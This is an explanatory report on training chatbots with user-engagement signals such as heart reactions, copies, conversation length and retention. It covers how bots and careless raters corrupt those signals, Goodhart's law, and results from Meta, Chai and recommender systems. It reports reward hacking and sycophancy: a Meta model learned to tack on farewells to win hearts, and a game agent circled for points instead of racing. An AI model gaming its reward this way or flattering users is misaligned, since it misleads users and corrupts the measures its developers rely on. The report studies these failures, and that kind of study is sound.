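# User engagement as a reward signal for AI training, and its corruption by bots and inattentive raters

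## How engagement becomes a reward, and four ways it is corrupted

Companies that run chatbots record which replies users copy or mark with a heart or thumb, whether users write back, and whether they return the next day. A user signal is a recorded action like these, treated as evidence of how good an output was. Developers can train a model on user signals so that it produces more of whatever drew the response. They can also use similar records to pay raters, the people hired to judge AI outputs, based on time spent, number of judgements submitted, or rate of agreement with other raters. Both uses rely on what researchers call a proxy, something easy to count that stands in for something hard to observe.

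A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, a judgement the user chose to give. Copying an answer is implicit feedback, because the user only wanted the text and the developer infers a judgement from the act. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that explicit feedback is expensive and scarce because people must interrupt what they are doing to give it, whereas clicks and copies accumulate in the logs anyway.

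### From a judgement to a trained model

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. It can then produce many plausible answers, but it has no particular tendency to produce the one a person would find most useful. Developers usually add that tendency through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers, people judge them, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts how people would judge it. The original model, now called the policy because it is a rule for choosing outputs, then writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) had the policy write four candidate answers to a prompt and trained it on the one that scored best, with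 a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

Nobody judges the answers in that last stage. The reward model can score millions of them, and any mistakes it has learned go uncorrected while the policy trains against it.

The judgements often come as preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same prompt and a record of which one somebody judged better. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that this format is used because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. He cautions that the chosen answer is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

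To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. People have long used it to rate players and predict winners in board games and sports, as Sun, Shen and Ton recount. If the reward model gives output A the score $r_A$ and output B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores matters (102 and 101 would also give 73%), so a score means little outside the comparison it came from. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's social chatbots. They used average scores to find the prompts their model handled badly, but longer conversations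 scored systematically lower whatever their difficulty, and the selection ended up with four times too much role-play and romance.

A heart on a single reply has no rival output to compare with. Here developers train a yes/no classifier, which turns its raw score $u$ for the reply into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ that the user will react. With $s = 1$ if the reaction came and $s = 0$ if it did not, training minimises the loss

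$$L = -\left[\, s \log p + (1 - s) \log (1 - p) \,\right]$$

If the classifier predicted a 2% chance of a heart, the loss is about 3.9 if the user tapped it and about 0.02 if the user did nothing. Han and colleagues report that only about 0.1% of messages from the Meta AI chatbot received a "Love" reaction, so a classifier that always predicted "no" would be right 99.9% of the time. They therefore raised the share of hearts to 10% in their training set of a million examples. They then used the classifier's predicted probability as a reward, alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

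More recently, *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a language model to predict a user's whole response to an item, meaning any likes, shares, favourites, dislikes and comments. The training data is a filtered sample of a Chinese-language platform's logs, which cover 2.5 million users and 636 million events. The model is then frozen and used as the source of reward.

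### Behaviour as reward, behaviour as pay

Training a model on users' behaviour and paying raters according to theirs raise similar problems, but they differ in who or what adapts to the measure. When a chatbot is trained on how many hearts users tap, the model changes in response to the count, while the users gain nothing from tapping. When an employer pays raters by their hours, clicks or agreements, the raters have a reason to change their behaviour.

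Employers use such measures because they cannot observe attention directly. According to Lambert, professional workforces generate the preference data for the most popular language models, usually through outside vendors. He says a small contract is about $500,000. It might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and buyers should expect to discard more of the early batches for poor quality. These buyers want an easy sign that a person read both answers before choosing, and the software already records time on task and agreement with colleagues.

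The system that Nie and colleagues describe also combines the two practices. Trained annotators' preferences supplied the main reward, and user signals had a supporting role because they stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. A pay rule that encourages careless judging would therefore harm such a system indirectly, by corrupting its reward model.

### Four sources of error

**Real behaviour that does not track benefit.** Users can act sincerely in ways that are misread as signs of benefit. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to cancel a subscription, gets a wrong answer, and has to ask twice more. One of the signals that Nie and colleagues modelled is whether the user writes again within ten minutes, so the wrong answers would score well. The same researchers found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, but not when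 the chatbot asks a useful clarifying question early on. A reward model trained on thumbs-ups then favours pleasantries, and long answers over short questions. Han and colleagues found that their classifier gave low scores to correct refusals, since users seldom send a heart after a refusal. Approval can also reward sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. In *Over Optimization*, another chapter of the textbook, Lambert cites the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI soon withdrew.

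**Feedback missing in a pattern.** People often copy a good factual answer into their notes, but they rarely copy a friendly chat reply, even when they enjoy it. Wang and colleagues write this as $Y = Y^* \cdot T$, where $Y^*$ is 1 if the user liked the output and $T$ is 1 if the user is disposed to act on it. The developer sees only $Y$, which is 0 both when the user disliked the output and when the user liked it but did not act. The probability that a user who liked an output leaves a recorded sign of it is called the propensity, and it varies with the kind of output. Suppose users like 60 out of 100 factual answers and 60 out of 100 chat replies, with propensities of 50% and 5%. The log will show 30 copies against 3, and a reward model that treats missing feedback as dislike will rate the factual answers as ten times as good. More data does not correct this, because the feedback will still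 be missing in the same pattern. The pattern also gives the reward model a shortcut. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model could predict reactions from the use alone, regardless of the reply's quality.

**Entries from bots or inattentive people.** An inattentive rater may pick the left-hand answer every time, and a bot may press thumbs-up on a thousand replies, similar to click fraud in advertising. These entries contaminate the data because they don't reflect anyone's considered judgement. The harm depends on whether the bad entries favour one answer. Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B. If a fifth of all entries are coin flips, A's recorded share falls to 74% and the gap between the two Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from about 1.39 to 1.05,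 but A still ranks first. If two fifths of the entries instead come from accounts that always vote for B, A's share falls to 48% and B ranks first.

Some evidence suggests that scattered disagreement does little harm in training. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair predicted the unanimous verdicts with 71.0% accuracy, compared with 70.9% for one trained only on unanimous pairs and 66.8% for the untrained starting model. But when tested against randomly chosen single labels, the first model scored 60.2% and the untrained one 59.0%, so noise in the test hid most of the improvement. These trained annotators disagreed about how engaging a reply was, which is a much milder problem than bots or raters who do not read.

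**Gaming** occurs when a person or a training process adapts to the measure. Han and colleagues found that when they optimised hard for hearts, their model began ending messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises in ways that do not serve its purpose. Training can cause it without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever scores well. People who are paid by a measure can also game it deliberately. A rater paid by the hour can leave the task open while doing something else, one paid per judgement can skim, and one paid for agreement can vote for whichever answer the others will probably choose.

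A single episode can involve several of these errors. The farewells drew hearts because real users already tended to send them at the end of a conversation, a habit that was harmless until training began to optimize for hearts.

### Goodhart's law and the corrupted reward channel

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lambert applies the law to reward models and distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, the policy earns higher scores from the reward model even on new prompts, but the score only approximates what people wanted.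 Quality usually improves with the score for a while, then peaks and declines as the score keeps rising. Lambert reproduces an experiment by Anthropic researchers who split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's gains in that model's score stopped carrying over to the other's.

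Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the problem in formal terms. An agent moves between states, and each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. The agent never sees it. It sees an observed reward

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

where $C_s$ is a corruption function that may leave the true value alone in one state and replace it with something else in another. Their running example is an agent trained on a boat-racing game, which learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same targets over and over. It collected a high score and lost every race. Ordinary noise is an easier problem, because errors in both directions cancel over many observations. Corruption stays attached to particular states, and an agent in search of high reward goes looking for exactly those.

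Their impossibility result assumes that any assignment of true rewards to states is possible, and so is any corruption function. Every world then has a counterpart in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ but the agent observes the same rewards. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns 90 points of true reward over 100 steps in one, it earns 10 in the other. Compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, every strategy therefore has a worst-case shortfall at least half as large as the worst strategy's. Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since the assumption removes any link between observed and true reward. In practice, the theorem gives developers a reason to state how they expect the two to be related.

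Assuming that corruption is rare is not enough to guarantee that the agent does well. According to a further result, an agent can still fall short by nearly the maximum possible amount when the number of corrupt states is capped and the environment is easy in other respects. This holds even for an agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true one, because it cannot tell which states are corrupt.

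It helps to observe a state's reward from more than one place. In the standard setup, an agent learns a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other observation to expose a falsely high reward. If the agent can also learn the reward from elsewhere, it can recover the true rewards when, for every state, either at least one observation comes from a place known to be safe, or observations come from more than $2q$ places and at most $q$ places are corrupt. With $q = 2$ and five observations, at least three are correct, so a majority vote gives the true reward. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to a safe place would be a careful evaluation of a sample of replies, made outside the live conversation by somebody with no stake in the count of hearts.

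The majority rule depends on errors being confined to a few sources. Everitt and colleagues consider this assumption natural for faulty sensors but less natural for people who misjudge systematically. If most users enjoy flattery, polling more of them adds votes for the wrong answer. Similarly, a thousand accounts controlled by one operator do not provide independent reports.

Where no second view is available, they propose optimising less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random among all states above some threshold of observed reward, instead of seeking the highest. They tested this on a small grid with four good tiles, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A standard learning algorithm averaged 0.92 in observed reward and 0.009 in true reward. The quantilising agents averaged about the same observed reward but between 0.67 and 0.77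 in true reward, though single runs varied widely. With only one good tile, their average true reward fell to between 0.05 and 0.38.

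## Choosing what to measure: clicks, time, reactions or return visits

A developer can limit the damage from a poor signal by optimising less hard for it, and can also start with a better signal. A chatbot's logs contain about ten candidates, from a single click to whether the person still uses the product two weeks later. They differ in how often they appear, how long the developer has to wait for them, and how many things besides a good answer can produce them.

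Conversation length is an example of the last problem, since users who keep getting wrong answers also keep writing. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were fresh attempts at an earlier request, in which the user clarified it or reacted to the previous answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback, rarely praise, in 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn on. Some of these messages were ordinary collaboration, such as asking for more detail in a story, but a developer who had rewarded long conversations in this data would often have rewarded answers that users had to correct.

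| Signal | What it records | How common and how soon | What else produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | The user opened an item or link | Very common; immediate | A misleading title or picture |
| Dwell time | How long an item stayed on screen | Available for almost every item; seconds or minutes | Confusing text; a user who walked away |
| Conversation length | Number of turns, or total time | Available for every conversation, once it ends | Repeated failure to get an answer |
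| Reply within a time limit | Whether the user wrote again within, say, ten minutes | Available for every answer, once the limit passes | A correction or complaint |
| Regeneration request | The user wanted another answer to the same prompt | Fairly rare (4.8% of WildChat messages repeated a request unchanged); soon after the answer | Curiosity about other versions; a technical fault |
| Copying | The user took the text elsewhere | More common for factual answers than for chat; soon after the answer | A wish to check the text, or to show someone a mistake |
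| Emoji reaction | The user attached a heart or similar | About 0.1% of Meta AI messages for hearts; usually immediate | A friendly goodbye; fondness for the chatbot's persona |
| Thumbs up or down | The user gave a verdict | Rare; usually immediate | Thanks at the end of a chat; anger at a correct refusal |
| Text of the next message | What the user said about the answer, if anything | Common for corrections and clarifications (27% of WildChat messages), rare for praise (1.3%); one turn later | A vague first request; a change of mind |
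| Retention | Whether the user came back | Available for every user; days or weeks later | Habit; a job that requires the product |

Signals with an obvious meaning are scarce, and those available for every answer tend to be ambiguous. Retention poses a different problem because it is recorded per user rather than per answer. If someone reads forty replies and returns the following week, that return is a single data point that doesn't show which replies led to it. Han and colleagues warn that signals like this, which arrive late or have little to do with particular responses, can be much harder to model.

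Interface design also affects how often users give a signal. To leave a heart on a Meta AI message, a user has to press and hold it, so the 0.1% figure presumably reflects that effort as well as people's feelings. On social media, such effects can be large. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal Meta document about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of people turned it on themselves, but when Meta turned it on for them, 35% left it on. If reaction rates change after a developer moves a button, the change may therefore reflect the button's new position rather than users' opinions of the AI's responses.

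### Meta's three criteria

Han and colleagues chose hearts because there were enough of them to train on, they correlated with longer-term satisfaction, and they were easy to read as positive or negative. The researchers recommend the same criteria to others, but admit that the choice of a signal often begins with "vibes" and that they check it later by examining the outputs of models trained on it.

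The first condition depends heavily on how widely the product is used. At Meta AI's rate, a company needs about 100 million messages to collect 100,000 hearts, the number in Han and colleagues' training set. That is feasible for Meta but not for most smaller developers.

For the second, they compared hearts, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs as predictors of retention. They counted a user as retained if the user was active between 8 and 14 days after first trying Meta AI. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes/no outcome vary with each of several factors, and controlled for variables such as the number of prompts and image requests on the first day. Hearts had the strongest positive association with retention. Thumbs-ups had a weaker positive association, and thumbs-downs had a negative one.

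A correlation between leaving hearts and returning does not show that getting more users to leave hearts would make more of them return. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 new users, of whom 200 are enthusiasts and 800 are only trying it out. Among the enthusiasts, 50% leave a heart and 60% return. Among the others, 5% leave a heart and 20% return. Within each group, users are equally likely to return whether or not they left a heart. Of the 140 people who left hearts, 68 return, or 49%. Of the 860 who did not, 212 return, or 25%. Users who leave hearts are about twice as likely to return, even though leaving a heart has no effect on whether anyone does.

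Controlling for first-day activity accounts for enthusiasm only to the extent that enthusiasts send more prompts. It does not account for differences in what people want from the chatbot. Someone looking for company has more reason both to leave a heart and to return than someone with a single question about tax.

The company could get more convincing evidence by randomly assigning users to two versions of the chatbot, one of which attracts more hearts, and comparing how many return. Han and colleagues ran live A/B tests, but they report the rate of hearts as the outcome, and they suspect that the farewells their model learned to produce could gain approval at the expense of long-term use. The result of a retention experiment would also apply only to the change it tested. If better answers raised both hearts and retention, warmer goodbyes might not do the same.

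Social media companies face this problem when they decide how to weight each kind of action. A typical feed scores each post by adding up the predicted chances that the user will click on it, like it and so on, each multiplied by a weight. Cunningham and colleagues say there is no agreed way to find the weights that maximise long-term retention. Estimates from ordinary logs are biased by hidden differences between users, as in the example above. Experiments avoid this bias, but they must be large and long, so companies can test only a small fraction of the possible weights.

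The third condition, a clear meaning, guarantees less than it seems to, because a heart is plainly positive but doesn't show what the user liked. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who likes a photo of a celebrity at the Grammys may like the awards, the artist or the dress. Han and colleagues had a similar problem with hearts. People left them on factual answers that seemed correct, but the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

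### The longer record of recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos to show each person, have relied on user behaviour for much longer than chatbots have. Cunningham and colleagues based their account of this experience on a one-day workshop with 18 participants from universities and seven large platforms. Many figures in the account come from leaked company documents or participants' descriptions of unpublished experiments, so outsiders cannot check all of them.

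There is serious evidence for ranking feeds by engagement. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Workshop participants reported that such users also came back less. The ranked feeds also used measures of quality, so the difference cannot all be attributed to engagement, but people evidently made more use of a feed that took their behaviour into account.

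Another argument for using user signals to train chatbots is that they cost almost nothing to collect and grow with the number of users, whereas the supply of paid judgements depends on the budget. User signals also come from the people the product is for. Han and colleagues point out that expert annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. Jin and colleagues found that the requests in their WildChat data were more varied than those in two standard datasets of paid judgements, though only slightly more varied than those in the newer one.

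The difficulty is deciding which behaviour to use. YouTube originally promoted videos that attracted clicks, but found that people often clicked on a video and then abandoned it. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might open several videos with promising titles and find only someone talking about the match in a bedroom. In 2012 YouTube announced in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that it would instead favour videos that increased people's total viewing time, including time spent on the videos they watched afterwards. The company reasoned that people who watched more were happier with what they had found.

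Views fell by 20% immediately, while time spent watching rose. Creators began adapting at once, some by making their videos shorter so that more viewers would reach the end, and others by making them longer to accumulate more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this might backfire, since it was measuring the whole viewing session. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company thought the focus on watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

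In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), YouTube acknowledged that "not all watchtime is equal", giving the example of staying up late to watch random videos. It had begun asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counted watch time as "valued" only if the viewer gave four or five. Because most people never fill in a survey, YouTube trained a model to predict everyone's answers and tested it on responses left out of the training data. Some viewers may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so for news and information YouTube also used human evaluators' judgements of accuracy and authority.

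A change to a feed can have opposite effects on engagement in the short and long term. Cunningham and colleagues recount that when YouTube demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and begun to grow after three months. Facebook did roughly the reverse, removing several quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Companies usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In a test that short, the lower-quality feed would have looked better on activity in both cases.

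*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examines whether people want what they engage with. In February 2023, the researchers collected, for each of 806 Twitter users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. Because each person judged both selections, and the chronological one already reflected whom they had chosen to follow, the comparison isolates what the ranking added.

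The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Participants said they wanted to see the ranked tweets only slightly more, by 0.06, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The researchers had expected the ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, on the theory that a company testing for retention would end up favouring pleasant experiences. Readers did feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

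Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the same twenty or so tweets according to what each person said they wanted. The resulting selection was less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Asking people what they want therefore has side effects too. The study covers a single moment on one platform, and its participants, recruited through a crowd-work site, were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

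### Why time spent can mislead a well-meaning company

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that this problem can arise even if a platform only wants its users to be happy and does not put advertising revenue first. They compare the platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, which would have been fine if it had contained salad, but the guest is hoping that somebody will take the crisps away.

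In their model each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and the thoughtful self's preferences count as the user's real ones. The user looks at one item after another. An item is worth $\bar v$ on average for as long as the thoughtful self is interested, and $W$ is the value of doing something else with the time. After each item, the thoughtful self remains interested with probability $q$. Each item also has a probability $p$ of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without making a decision. The expected session length $E[T]$ and the expected net benefit $E[S]$ are then

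$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

provided the benefit is not negative, since otherwise the user does not visit at all. The fractions with $1-q$ cover the period of real interest. The fractions with $1-p$ cover the items that the user goes on consuming afterwards, which waste time worth $W$ each.

Suppose $\bar v = 2$, $W = 1$, $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0$. Sessions last five items on average, and the user gains 5 units of benefit. The platform then changes its content, and sessions grow to nine items. If they grow because the new content holds the thoughtful self's interest for longer ($q$ is now about 0.89), the user's benefit rises to 9. If they grow because the content is harder to put down ($p$ is now 0.8), the benefit falls to 1. The platform sees nine items in either case. If $p$ then reaches 5/6, sessions last ten items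 and the benefit is zero. Above that the user quits, so the platform would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

Return visits are a better guide in this model, because the thoughtful self decides whether to visit. But they only show whether the expected benefit is above zero. In the example, the user would have kept coming back while the benefit fell from 5 to almost nothing. The model also leaves out that real people return out of habit or because of a notification.

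In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, some content becomes more valuable as it becomes more gripping, at least up to a point, and until then engagement and benefit rise together. A platform needs to know whether its content is of this kind, and it cannot learn this from session length. The model was not built for chatbots, but it gives chatbot developers a reason to be more suspicious of time spent in open-ended companionship than of time spent on code that the user goes on to run.

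The workshop participants found that actions that take effort or show a purpose, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, were generally more informative about retention than quick ones. By the same logic, copying an answer should be more informative than clicking on it. Rare signals can also be valuable. At Facebook, people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when the company used signals such as closing a post to predict what people would dislike, and ranked posts accordingly, the share of users calling posts "worth your time" rose by 3.3% and the prevalence of inflammatory viral posts fell by 8–10%.

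A company can also show surveys about individual posts to a random sample of people, so the answers do not come mainly from the small group who react to everything. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. But small changes in wording alter the answers, and people asked to rate something out of five mostly choose four or five. One platform said that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

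### Learning from what users write next

Chatbot users often explain what was wrong with a response, which is feedback that most recommender systems lack. For example, a user who receives a chart and replies "Could you label the y-axis?" has identified a fault and a remedy. Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much a model can learn from these messages.

Liu and colleagues found the feedback in users' messages difficult to use, partly because it was hard to detect. When GPT-4o-mini looked for feedback in full conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any, and it found just 36% of the feedback that the researchers had marked by hand. Praise was also misleading. In LMSYS, a set of conversations from a website where people compare models, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users were praising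 the model for complying.

They therefore focused on complaints. For each test, they took 20,000 conversations and had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the original chatbots, write better answers. In one version they gave it the original answer and the user's complaint, and in another they gave it only the original request. They then trained two smaller models to imitate the new answers. The table gives the results for complaints from WildChat. MT-Bench consists of 80 short, human-written questions, and WildBench consists of longer, harder requests from real users.

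| Training answers | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Written from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Written using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on the short questions and hurt on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the requests in WildBench are already precise, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow precise instructions less closely. This is plausible because the method can train a model to assume things the user has not said. If a user asks for a week of dinner recipes and then mentions being vegetarian, the improved answer will be vegetarian, and the model is trained to give that answer to the first message alone. In a test on the LMSYS data, a reward model given only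 the original request scored the complaint-based answer above the fresh one 19% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, the figure was 48%.

Jin and colleagues report better results from similar material. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, revise its answers using users' follow-up messages, then trained it to prefer the revisions to the originals. Training with simulated users who pointed out mistakes in mathematical solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. On held-out WildChat users, the method also beat the researchers' baselines at following instructions and adapting to individual users.

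Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Jin and colleagues filtered their data much more heavily, keeping only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, and discarding any revision that a reward model scored below the original. They also gave the model a short written profile of each user, based on past conversations. In the recipe example, a profile that mentioned vegetarianism would turn a guess into a reasonable inference. Their model learned from the contrast between a worse answer and a better one, whereas Liu and colleagues' models only imitated the better one. Jin and colleagues' own comparisons support part of this explanation, since training on preferences worked better than imitation and filtering proved essential.

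Liu and colleagues also set a harder test for user feedback. They compared it with a fresh answer from a stronger model, which could fix many faults without being told about them. Jin and colleagues had the small model revise its own work, so a user's hint could help more.

Jin and colleagues' results are weaker evidence for learning from real complaints than they appear. Their most striking figure, a 77.9% win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, came from a different method, in which a reward model used the user's profile to pick the best and worst of 64 answers, without needing a follow-up message. In the WildChat experiments, they replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones written by Llama, so the users' complaints were about different text. The simulated users in the mathematics experiment pointed to errors that human annotators had already confirmed, whereas real users sometimes object to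 correct steps.

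## Training on user signals in live products

Three companies have published results from training on signals from users of their live products: Chai Research, which runs a companion-chat app; Meta; and Cursor, which makes a code editor. The results cover five systems and are all self-reported. Chai released its data, so outsiders can at least retrain its reward models, but the logs behind Meta's and Cursor's figures are private.

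### Chai: replies that keep people talking

Users of the Chai app chat with characters designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In early 2023 its chatbot was based on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made the replies bland. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes using the app's logs to make the chatbot more engaging.

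Their main label was whether the user kept talking. If the user stops writing after the chatbot's tenth reply, the simplest version of the rule marks that reply as a failure and the other nine as successes. A stricter version requires two further messages from the user, so it marks the last two replies as failures. Both versions mark at least one reply in every conversation as a failure, even if the user stopped for a reason unrelated to the chatbot. The researchers also tried a label that counts a reply as a success unless the user pressed the retry button to get another one.

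They trained reward models on these labels but did not change the chatbot's weights. For each user message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and the app displayed the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. This is a mild form of optimisation because it can only choose among replies that the chatbot already writes. If one reply in 1,000 would normally contain some phrase, showing the best of four can raise that to about four in 1,000 at most, however high the reward model scores the phrase.

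With 24 million training examples, the reward model still made conversations about 50% longer than they were without one, and the best configuration made them 70% longer. Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while making the reward model ten times larger added 5. Choosing from 16 candidate responses instead of four also lengthened conversations, but generating them took more computing. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%, so the researchers stayed with four.

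For retention, they assigned new users to one of three reward models or to none, and followed them for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The 70% gain in length and the retention gain of over 30% come from different experiments, although the paper's abstract suggests that one led to the other. In the retention experiment, the reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The one based on the retry label hardly changed the length but improved retention twice as much. One would expect this if some conversations are long because the replies keep missing the point.

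Star ratings gave a similar result. Predicting whether a reply would get at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9.8%, but predicting whether it would get four had no clear effect. Since 84% of ratings were four stars, the useful information was in the low ratings.

Irvine and colleagues report only relative gains, so a 30% rise could mean going from 10% of users to 13% or from 2% to 2.6%. Their average conversation length excludes conversations of more than 100 messages, because a few enormous ones made the average unstable. This is statistically sensible, but it removes the heaviest use, where it would be most useful to know whether people were enjoying themselves. The paper describes no reward hacking, but it also doesn't analyze how the replies changed or how users felt afterwards, which is where hacking would have been visible. It is also unfinished in places, with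 an "X%" where one result should be.

Chai put the method into its product anyway. In its company history, Chai dates the best-of-four reward model to March 2023. Chai credits the model with a "huge boost" to day-30 retention.

### Meta AI: replies that earn a heart

Chai's label favours any reply that the user answers. The heart reactions that Han and colleagues used at Meta AI came close to favouring replies that end the conversation, because people often tap a heart as they leave.

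The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three weighted the helpfulness reward at 0.7 and the safety reward at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Training ran for about 10,000 steps. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

Before this, the team had checked that the reward model could predict live behaviour. For each of ten earlier chatbots, they computed the average predicted chance of a heart on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared it with the change in hearts when that chatbot went live. The correlation was 0.95. But none of the ten had been trained to earn hearts, so training had not pushed any of them toward replies that the reward model overrated.

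| Weight on hearts | Predicted chance of a heart | Hearts in live use | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.21% | baseline (about 0.1%) | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 2.60% | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 2.93% | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The predictions are on a higher scale because hearts were deliberately over-represented in the training data. The predictions rose by 18% and 33% in relative terms, so the reward model predicted the direction correctly but overestimated the size. A 28% gain means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100.

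Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages don't mean much for Bradley-Terry scores. With the larger weight, the difference in scores is 0.25. For two answers that far apart, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a rater would prefer the one from the untouched version about 56% of the time. With the smaller weight, the figure is about 52%.

The gain in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. They also often included goodbyes. One high-scoring reply to a greeting began "Hello! It was nice chatting with you" and wished the user a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, the version with the largest weight answered with one farewell after another.

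Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, since users who had enjoyed a conversation tended to tap one at the end. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts. A chatbot trained against that model can therefore increase its reward by saying goodbye at any time, even though this doesn't make the user more satisfied.

The reward made this worse because it scored each reply separately. Suppose an ordinary reply has a 0.1% chance of getting a heart, a farewell has a 0.2% chance, and the conversation would naturally run for ten more replies. Carrying on would get 0.01 hearts on average, five times the 0.002 from saying goodbye now. The reward would still favor the farewell, because that single reply is twice as likely to get a heart as an ordinary one. The live test did not detect this loss either, because it measured hearts per message.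 Ending a conversation early removed the remaining messages from the count, so it did not lower the result.

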